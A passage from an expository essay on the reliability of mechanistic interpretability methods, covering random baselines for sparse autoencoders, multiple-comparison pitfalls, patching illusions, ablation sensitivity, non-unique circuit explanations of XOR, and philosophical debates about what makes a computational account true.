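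Another measurement did separate the networks. For each entry, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is token *t*'s share of the entry's total activation on the texts that activate it most. An entry active on only one token has an *H* of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an *H* of 3 bits. In trained models *H* rose towards the later layers, whereas in random models it tended to stay low. Only the trained models had entries that were active on many different words and still fitted a single description well.

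Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found what networks learn. They tested one family of models and used one language model to write and score the descriptions.

### Random dictionaries for trained networks

One can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each entry is, and a decoder, which adds up the entries' directions to rebuild the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting one of these parts. They tried three restrictions:

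- **Frozen decoder:** every direction keeps its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide when an entry is active keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

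They compared these with ordinary SAEs on four common measures. One, causal editing, replaces the entries' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves its other answers about Paris unchanged, such as that people there speak French.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Headline result for the baselines | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
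| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 30% of entries above 0.7 |
| Probing with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The figures come from more than one type of SAE and more than one setting, so small differences between columns mean little. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

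The headline results are less damaging than they look, because the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a good deal. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value *r*, we can write it as 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *u* can be trained to be any direction of length 1 at right angles to *r*. So the direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

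When the decoder directions were frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and causal editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. These two measures apparently distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, at least on average. Probing with a single entry does not, since at one setting the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE (chance is 0.50).

Even the frozen versions train one half of the SAE on real activations. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to audit a language model's predictions about clinical trials, included a completely untrained, random dictionary. The random dictionary's entries scored lower on interpretability than a trained SAE's.

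A trained dictionary can beat a random one and still be wrong. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and set it to use about 20 at a time, matching the true numbers, which nobody knows for a real model.

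In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. Each of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on each input, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. The other three recovered almost none but still accounted for about 67% of the variance, which shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong.

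Measures of interpretability need the same checks as the SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. CKNNA, an existing measure that compares how two sets of representations group similar items, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. The paper's own measures gave the untrained SAE and the random activations much lower scores than the trained SAEs, as a good measure should, but this result would be more convincing if someone other than the measures' designers had run the test.

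### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons.

An SAE gives researchers many chances to find a link that isn't real. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with deception, using a threshold that a feature with no link has a 5% chance of passing. Even if none of the features has a real link, she should expect 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 of them to pass, and she could report the strongest as findings.

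The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then has to pass at the 0.0005% level, which keeps the chance of any false hit at 5% or less. She could also retest the 500 hits on fresh texts. About 25 should pass by luck, and another round should leave one or two. Fresh texts do not help if all her deceptive texts share some other property, such as being longer than the honest ones.

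Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the size of the dictionary also explains the frozen decoder's good probing score. For almost any concept, some of the tens of thousands of random directions will line up with it by chance. Such a match still passes a test on fresh texts, because the direction does correlate with the concept. A researcher can detect chance matches only by measuring how well the best entry of a random dictionary scores.

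In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the salmon result in a copy of BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated significantly with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would not fully solve this problem. Even with random weights, BERT responds fairly consistently to the word "awful", so a probe can use information from the text to learn which words are positive and which are negative. To show that BERT has learned something about sentiment, a researcher has to compare it with random networks, not just with chance.

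Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The researcher computes some statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained network and for *B* random ones. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

They tried this with 20 random networks and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. When the task was identifying parts of speech, the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

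The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the 5% level. If even one random network does as well by luck, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and with a Bonferroni correction for testing all of them, a researcher would need at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

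### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, much as a pollster estimates a party's support from a sample of voters. The researcher begins by specifying three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer (with a probability for each), which explanations she will consider, and how she will measure error. An explanation *e* then has an expected error:

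*L*(*e*) = the expected value, over questions *q*, of the error between the network's answer to *q* and *e*'s answer

The best explanation is the one with the smallest *L*. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme, where the questions are about the effects of swaps and *L* is 1 minus the accuracy.

The researcher sees only a sample of questions and inputs, so she should also report how uncertain the result is. If she repeats a circuit search on 100 resampled sets of prompts, one attention head might appear in 98 of the resulting circuits and another in 41. A diagram of a single circuit would not show this difference.

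The proposal combines parts of the pragmatist and realist views. People choose the questions according to their purposes, but the network determines how large each explanation's error is. Several explanations may still tie for the smallest error. The framework also doesn't specify which questions to choose. A researcher who uses only simple template reviews may get a very precise estimate that does not hold for real reviews.

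### How interventions mislead

Intervening on a network usually gives better evidence of influence than a correlation does, but the intervention can create the effect it seems to reveal. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described one way this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Suppose the score along a direction *d* is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for hostile ones, but later layers ignore *d*. The score along another direction, *m*, is 0 for all ordinary reviews, but later layers would respond if it changed. Neither direction carries sentiment to the output. Now we patch along *v = (d + m)/√2*, which lies halfway between them, from a favourable review into a hostile one:

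1. The hostile review has scores of (−1, 0) along *d* and *m*, so its score along *v* is −1/√2.
2. The favourable review has scores of (1, 0), so its score along *v* is 1/√2.
3. The patch adds the difference, √2, times *v*, which adds 1 to the score along *d* and 1 to the score along *m*.
4. The hostile review now has scores of (0, 1). Later layers respond to the change in *m*, and the output becomes favourable.

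The patch makes *v* seem to carry sentiment by activating a dormant pathway that the network does not use for ordinary reviews. A method that trains a direction to have the largest possible effect, such as distributed alignment search, could easily select *v*. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in language models, including on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence.

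Patching the whole activation would expose the problem in this example. The hostile review's scores would change from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), *m* would stay at 0 and the output would not change. In the sentiment experiments on GPT-2 small, patching all directions reversed the verdict more often than patching the sentiment direction alone. This is the opposite of the pattern in the example, though a dormant pathway could still have contributed.

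In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated their directions.

A sensible explanation could meet the definition. Suppose one neuron holds a value *s*, another holds −*s*, and later layers add the two. The sum is always 0 on ordinary text, but patching the first neuron alone changes the sum and therefore the output. The first neuron's direction is a mixture of a dormant part (the sum) and an ignored part (the difference), like *v*. Yet it seems reasonable to say that this neuron carries *s* to the later layers and that the other neuron cancels its effect.

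The disagreement is therefore partly about what it means for a network to use a direction. An explanation of the model's behaviour on ordinary text should leave out dormant pathways, but a prediction of what steering will do has to include them.

Causal abstraction has a related weakness. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers who allow arbitrarily complicated maps between a network and an algorithm can fit an algorithm even to a random network. A high interchange score is much stronger evidence that the network implements the algorithm when the map is simple, such as a rotation, and the same procedure gives low scores on random networks.

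Researchers usually score a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They have to choose what to replace the ablated activations with, such as zeros, averages over many prompts or values from another prompt, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in 2024 that scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to such choices.

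For example, suppose a model favours the word "positive" over "negative" by 5 points on a favourable review. The circuit contributes 3 points, and a component outside it adds 2 points on every review, favourable or not. If we replace the outside component's output with zero, the circuit keeps 3 of the 5 points and scores 60%. If we replace it with its average, all 5 points remain and the circuit scores 100%. Both scores are correct, because zeroing requires the circuit to produce the whole preference, while averaging requires it to produce only the part that depends on the review. Miller and colleagues similarly concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

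Another problem with ablation is self-repair. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the hydra effect. Suppose one head adds 4 points to the right answer's score and a backup head adds 1. If the backup's contribution rises to 4 when we ablate the first head, the total falls only from 5 to 4, so the first head seems to contribute 1 point. If we hold the backup at its original value during the ablation, the total falls to 1, and we recover the first head's contribution of 4.

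Both figures are correct. The first shows how much worse the model will perform if the head is deleted, and the second is needed to explain how the intact model reached its answer.

### An audit of published claims

A sound experiment can still mislead readers if researchers describe it too strongly. Joshi and colleagues estimated from a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers that about half of published claims can be read as too strong in this way. They assigned each claim two levels on Pearl's ladder, one for the method and one for the wording. They counted "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

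Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 were worded at a higher level than their method (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). The gap was two levels in 23 claims and one level in the other 76, usually because a paper described a patching result with a word such as "encodes". Papers about circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, compared with 35% for applied work. Lack of space does not seem to be the cause, since the rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

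These figures are rough, because language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the original annotations, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the 0.6 target Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. In the repeat, Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of the claims. Humans defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction.

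The rules also tended to rate claims as stronger than they were. A paper that said a layer "may encode" sentiment received the same level as one that said it "encodes" sentiment. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47.0%. They warn against citing the study as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

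One can also dispute the decision to treat "represents" as a counterfactual claim. A researcher who has intervened on a direction and ruled out the obvious rival interpretations can reasonably say that the model represents sentiment there, without meaning that it does so only there. The audit gives good evidence that papers use such words loosely, but much weaker evidence about how often the papers are wrong.

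### What a discriminating test needs

As with the lie detector, the value of a pass depends on how much more often true claims pass than false ones. A strict test can therefore be useful even if it rejects many true claims. If 60% of true claims and 3% of false ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 20.

Null models help researchers estimate how often false claims pass, provided that they choose a null model in which the particular claim is false:

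| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode sentiment from layer 12 | The same probe with shuffled labels |
| Training made sentiment easier to decode there | The same probe on many random networks |
| This direction influences the verdict | Equally large changes in random directions |
| This direction tracks sentiment and not nice words | Reviews in which the two come apart |
| This SAE entry is unusually good at detecting sentiment | The best entry of a random dictionary of the same size |

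As a comparison, Tigges and colleagues swapped the score along a random direction. This barely changed the activation, because a random direction in Pythia-1.4b typically captures only about 2% of the distance between two activations. A harder and fairer comparison would be to push the activation as far in a random direction as the swap moves it along the tested direction.

The last row of the table avoids the problem of 10,000 separate tests. The researcher builds 99 random dictionaries and records the best score in each. If the best entry of her trained dictionary beats all 99, the p-value is 0.01, however many entries the dictionaries contain.

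She also needs cases where the structure is real, because a test that rejects everything never produces a false hit. She can get these from the artificial activations with known directions or from models with planted ground truth.

A researcher should choose the layer, the ablation method and the pass mark before she sees any results. If she tests a false claim with ten ablation methods, each with an independent 5% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one passes it is about 40%.

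## Is there one correct account of a computation?

Even a researcher who takes all these precautions may end up with two different accounts of the same behaviour, both of which pass every test. Exclusive or (XOR) is a simple example. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- **Method A:** (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)
- **Method B:** (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

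| *a*, *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* AND NOT *b* | *b* AND NOT *a* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods give the same output for every input but use different intermediate variables. If a network gets all four answers right, we know that it computes XOR, but not whether it uses method A.

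Interventions can often test that claim. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but replace the activations at one site with those from (1, 1). If the network uses method A and the site holds *a* OR *b*, that value becomes 1 while *a* AND *b* stays at 0, so the output changes to 1. If the network uses method B and the site holds *a* AND NOT *b*, the value is 0 for both inputs, so the output stays at 0.

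An account is identifiable if the evidence and our assumptions leave only one possibility. Often they leave an equivalence class, a set of accounts that we cannot tell apart with the available experiments.

### Counting the accounts of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to search for explanations exhaustively, and they did so in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they removed neurons and connections, kept every remaining part that still computed XOR by itself, and looked for logic gates that matched its neurons. In the algorithm-first search, they began with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. Uniqueness failed at four points:

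| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Methods A and B both fit perfectly |
| Where are the algorithm's variables? | 159 perfect placements for the two methods together |

They then repeated the search on many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

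These totals exaggerate the disagreement, as another XOR network in the same paper shows. One of its circuits has 24 readings, and in some of them a certain neuron computes "not both" while in others it computes "neither". The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. If we count activations above −0.003 as 1, the neuron computes "not both", and if we count only those above 0.321, it computes "neither". We have to choose between these readings only because the search requires each neuron to hold a yes-or-no value. Without that requirement, we can say that the activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises.

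The algorithm-first search of that network tested 56 formulas for XOR and found four that fit, with 12 placements in total. Two of the four are the same formula written differently, since "at least one and not both" means the same as "not (both or neither)". The other two also differ only in how they are written, and both include a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. All four use AND and OR, as method A does, and none uses method B's variables. In all 12 placements, *a* AND *b* (or its negation) is at the same neuron, while *a* OR *b* can be at either of two others.

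Interventions on this network ruled out method B. The main question they left open was which of two similar neurons to count. The circuit-first search, which did not use interchange interventions, produced 114,230 readings of the same network. The network in the table is a harder case because methods A and B both fit it perfectly.

### What makes an account more or less unique

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* varied the design and training of small networks to find out when several circuits do the same job. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use few connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness. The task mattered more. As the researchers simplified it, the networks came to rely on a single causal pathway but had more and more redundant circuits.

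Méloux and colleagues found that the number of accounts fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, though the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

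Testing the circuits on more inputs eliminates some of them. Two circuits that give the same outputs on the four XOR inputs may give different outputs on (0.2, 0.9), and we can keep the one that matches the full network. But one circuit may match the network better near the training inputs and another far from them, and the definition of a circuit doesn't specify which region matters more. Training also barely constrains what the network does with an input such as (0, 10), so a circuit's failure to reproduce that output may be weak evidence about how the network computes XOR.

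### Maps that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm only together with a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible map, we can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
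2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The XOR example shows roughly why this works. By the second condition, the four inputs produce four different activations at a given layer. We can pick any algorithm for XOR and define the map so that each activation corresponds to the values the algorithm's variables take for that input. A swap may create a combination of values that no input produces, such as *a* OR *b* = 0 with *a* AND *b* = 1. The map must turn this combination back into an activation, and we can define it to give one from which the later layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that such activations exist.

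This map works like a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

They therefore tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks of several layers. On the puzzle about two matching pairs that Geiger and colleagues had used, the most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy for a network with random weights. Guessing would give about 50%.

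They also used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the answer is Juana. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. With a non-linear map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size they tried from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they fail the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

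The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

The successful maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were not in their training sentences. They had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for who gives and who receives. Testing a map on new material can therefore expose some spurious matches, though these maps did succeed on new sentences with familiar names.

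### The dilemma about which maps to allow

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. Sutter and colleagues argue that a perfect score may be meaningless if we allow complicated maps, but that we may miss variables the network stores in a non-linear form if we allow only linear ones. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers debated the same question about probes without agreeing on an answer.

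Causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, so restricting it to them needs a separate justification. One argument is that a layer usually begins by multiplying its input activations by a matrix, so it can immediately use a variable stored linearly. But a few more layers could also extract a variable stored non-linearly, so the argument supports only a preference for linear maps.

The evidence is also mixed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way, but nobody then knew of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. The paper also reports that some neuroscientists think even linear maps from brains to computer models are too permissive. The lack of examples in language models would be stronger evidence against non-linear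 storage if researchers had searched as hard with non-linear maps as with linear ones.

In the experiment on naming the recipient, the linear score rose as the model learned the task, while the non-linear score was high from the start. This suggests that the linear map was measuring something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map itself may have been performing part of the task.

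### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had already argued about whether a loose enough mapping makes every claim about computation true. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements any simple program that runs without inputs. Suppose a program alternates between two states, P and Q. A rock's temperature changes and its atoms move, so its physical state is slightly different in each of four successive minutes. If we call the first and third states P and the second and fourth Q, the rock has gone through P, Q, P, Q.

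Around 1990, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, an old word processor. He concluded that an object computes only relative to someone who interprets it, not intrinsically.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement a program, a system must also be one that would have done what the program specifies if it had been in another state or received another input. The rock doesn't meet this condition under Putnam's mapping, because if someone had warmed it at the start, it would have entered physical states that the mapping doesn't label.

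Interchange interventions test this sort of counterfactual, because they put part of a network into a state it would not otherwise have been in. They therefore rule out Putnam's mapping, but the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem pass every such test, so testing counterfactuals is not enough if the map can be as complicated as we like.

Chalmers saw a similar gap in his own reply. He showed that a system can satisfy the counterfactuals for any program with the right inputs and outputs if it keeps a record of its inputs and has a part with many possible states, such as a dial. The theorem's second condition provides such a record, because each activation can come from only one input.

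He closed the gap by treating a program's state as a combination of several variables, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system. The strictest form of causal abstraction has the same requirement, because each variable gets its own group of neurons. Letting a map mix the neurons before dividing them into groups weakens that requirement, slightly if the map is a rotation and almost completely if it can be any reversible function. We can't simply go back to separate neurons, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons.

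We can usefully compare accounts by how much of the computation the map performs. To map a wall to WordStar, someone would have to work out what WordStar does and build all of it into the map. Similarly, an eight-layer map trained on sentences about Juana and Kristi can supply a method that the random network lacks. A rotation fitted to a trained network adds much less, and we can estimate how much by fitting rotations to random networks.

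### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps are not safe either. They imagine a researcher who claims that a model chooses a singular or plural verb according to the subject's gender, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent English model works like this. Suppose that at some layer the model has one direction for gender and another for grammatical number, and that the number direction affects the verb.

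We can see how the trick works with two scores. Let *g* be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let *n* be −3 for singular subjects and +3 for plural ones. The researcher's map describes each activation by two new coordinates:

*z*₁ = *g*  and  *z*₂ = *n* − 3*g*

This map is linear and reversible, and *z*₁ is gender. "The man" has *g* = −1 and *n* = −3, so *z*₂ is 0. She swaps in *z*₁ from "the woman" and keeps *z*₂ at 0. When she translates back, *g* is 1 and *n* is 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, so the model writes "are". The model never connects gender to the verb. Gender seems to control the verb here only because she chose to hold *z*₂ fixed.

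The example resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, but here both directions may be active on ordinary text. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that invertible linear maps can produce one whenever the two directions exist and the activations are separated clearly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

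They also found parasite features in real models. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made Pythia-1b behave as if gender controlled the verb. In another task, they steered sentiment using a feature for whether a text was about food or entertainment. A researcher who believed that the model judges food more harshly than films could have mistaken this result for evidence.

Unlike the rule about gender and verbs, some parasite features look plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might have a variable for this carry. Rotations failed to find one in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map seemed to succeed. Replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned map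 could produce changes of this kind.

Sutter and colleagues then ablated the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions gave an average of 99.12%. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the supposed variable. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have compensated for its removal, so the ablation is strong but not conclusive evidence against the carrying explanation.

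The account depends on the two directions being causally unrelated in the model's normal operation, but its definition of "causally unrelated" is only informal. We can use our knowledge of English to judge whether gender and verb number are unrelated, but to judge a case like carrying in addition, a researcher must already know something about how the model adds, which is what she was trying to find out.

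### Stricter criteria

One reply to all these results is that the criteria were too lenient. A circuit that reproduces four outputs has passed a very weak test, and nobody should be surprised that many circuits pass it. Stricter criteria can reduce the number of accounts in several ways:

- We can count accounts as the same if they differ only in notation, such as "not both" and the negation of "both".
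- We can let variables have more than two values, so that one graded variable replaces several yes-or-no readings.
- We can require an account to explain why leaving out the rest of the network does no harm. Méloux and colleagues think that causal abstraction could provide this, because in its full form it has to account for all the network's states.
- We can require the map to work on new material and to fail on random networks.

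In the network where four formulas fit, differences in notation account for half of the formulas and a redundant step accounts for the rest. The strongest version of the reply is that the enormous counts mostly measure how many ways the same thing can be written. But no one has shown this for the network that fits both methods, or found a criterion that reliably leaves exactly one account of a trained network.

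Preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by its simplicity in their experiments, and they ask why one extra neuron should be enough to reject an entirely different algorithm.

### Several accounts can be true

Pluralists reply that we never had a reason to expect only one account. "The network computes XOR", "it uses OR and AND" and a full list of its weights can all be true, because they describe the same calculation in different amounts of detail. In the earlier addition example, a site that stores *a* and *b* separately also lets us recover *a + b*, so an account in terms of *a* and *b* and an account in terms of their sum are both true, at different levels.

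Méloux and colleagues anticipated this and compared only accounts with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. They count two accounts as incompatible if the accounts specify different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Methods A and B are at the same level of detail, so a pluralist can't reconcile them by calling one a summary of the other.

Two different accounts of a network's computation can both be true. According to one account, swapping activations at certain neurons makes the network behave as if we had changed the value of *a* OR *b*. According to another, swapping activations at certain groups of neurons makes it behave as if we had changed the value of *a* AND NOT *b*. These accounts are compatible because they describe the effects of different swaps. They conflict only if we add to either one the claim that the network uses that method and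 no other.

Pluralism seems to me the best explanation of many of the cases Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible, particularly those in which one algorithm fits in two places. But it doesn't help with parasite features or with maps that fit random networks. Those accounts pass the same tests but falsely describe what the network does on ordinary inputs, so a pluralist needs a way to rule them out.

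### What all the accounts share

Another reply is to believe only what all accounts in the equivalence class share. Joshi and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say identifiability concerns which structure we can recover, not which entities exist. Philosophers call a similar view structural realism, and Worrall's defence of Fresnel's equations is its best-known modern example.

By this standard, we should believe that the network with 12 placements has a particular neuron for *a* AND *b*, or equivalently for its negation, because every placement includes it. We should not believe that *a* OR *b* belongs to one of the two candidate neurons rather than the other.

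How much we can believe depends on the size of the class of accounts that fit the evidence. Suppose the evidence determines two concepts up to their order and scale. One researcher may report the coordinates (sentiment, topic) and another (3 × topic, −2 × sentiment), but sentiment has its own coordinate in both accounts. If the evidence also allows any reversible mixing of the concepts, a third researcher may report (sentiment + topic, sentiment − topic). Sentiment has no coordinate of its own in this account, so the evidence doesn't justify believing that it has one.

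Better data can narrow the set of accounts that fit. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. If the pairs vary enough, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers those concepts, though not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them.

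A related proposal uses symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to the output. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of the function |*z*|, which has the same value if we replace *z* with −*z*. Similarly, if we swap two neurons in a hidden layer along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. An explanation that depends on the order of the neurons is therefore partly about how we numbered them.

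*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) includes a symmetry in its definition of interpretability. Under this symmetry, a person should get the same result whether she runs the model and translates its output into her own terms, or translates the input first and works out the answer herself.

Joshi and colleagues criticise the approach of defining interpretability by symmetries because it does not yet specify how breaking a symmetry leads to the failures that researchers see. They also say it may favour structure that humans find easy to understand and overlook structure that matters more to the model's behaviour.

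Structural realism also faces an older objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell's version of the view in 1928. If we say only that some relation with a certain structure holds among things in the world, we say almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things has relations with that structure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes a similar point about reversible maps instead of relations. A structural realist about networks must therefore limit which relations count, for example to causal relations between variables that later layers can easily read, and so faces the same choice about maps as everyone else.

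She also has to decide which experiments define the equivalence class. If only completed experiments count, a new test can change which claims are common to all the accounts. It is more plausible to count every experiment that someone could run. For a network, this set is fairly well defined, because the weights determine the result of every intervention. But then we may not know which accounts belong to the class, and a claim that all the known accounts share could still be false.

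### What would settle the matter for large models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, and results from small networks don't settle whether large models have more or fewer accounts. In small networks, wider layers increased the number of equivalent circuits, but learning more tasks at once reduced the number of accounts. Large models have very wide layers and also learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that non-uniqueness might be less of a problem in large models, but say that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

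The most direct test of a set of criteria would use models with planted ground truth. Researchers could build method A into part of a large network, train the rest on ordinary tasks, and ask colleagues to find the method using the criteria. If method B also passed, the criteria would be too lenient. If only the planted method passed, and this held for many models and methods, we could trust the criteria more. The planted part might still be easier to find than anything a network learns by itself.

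A theorem could show that certain evidence fits only one account, up to differences that don't matter. Someone would still have to check the theorem's assumptions, such as that sentiment and topic vary separately often enough in the texts.

Researchers can also search for rival accounts of a particular computation. One team proposes an account, and another tries to build a different one that passes the same tests. If the second team succeeds, the teams find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different outputs, as we did with the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 0), and run it. If both accounts predict the same result for every possible intervention, the teams disagree only about how to describe the network's causal structure.

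Most practical claims require much less than a unique account of the whole model. Suppose someone wants to know whether a chatbot uses the reviewer's name to judge a review. She does not need to choose between two proposed circuits for sentiment if neither uses the name, but she does need to know that no other pathway lets the name affect the verdict. She can test this by changing the names and by patching the activations at the name. The question is still hard to answer in a large model because she has to rule out pathways she has not thought of.

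## Does practical success show that a claim is true?

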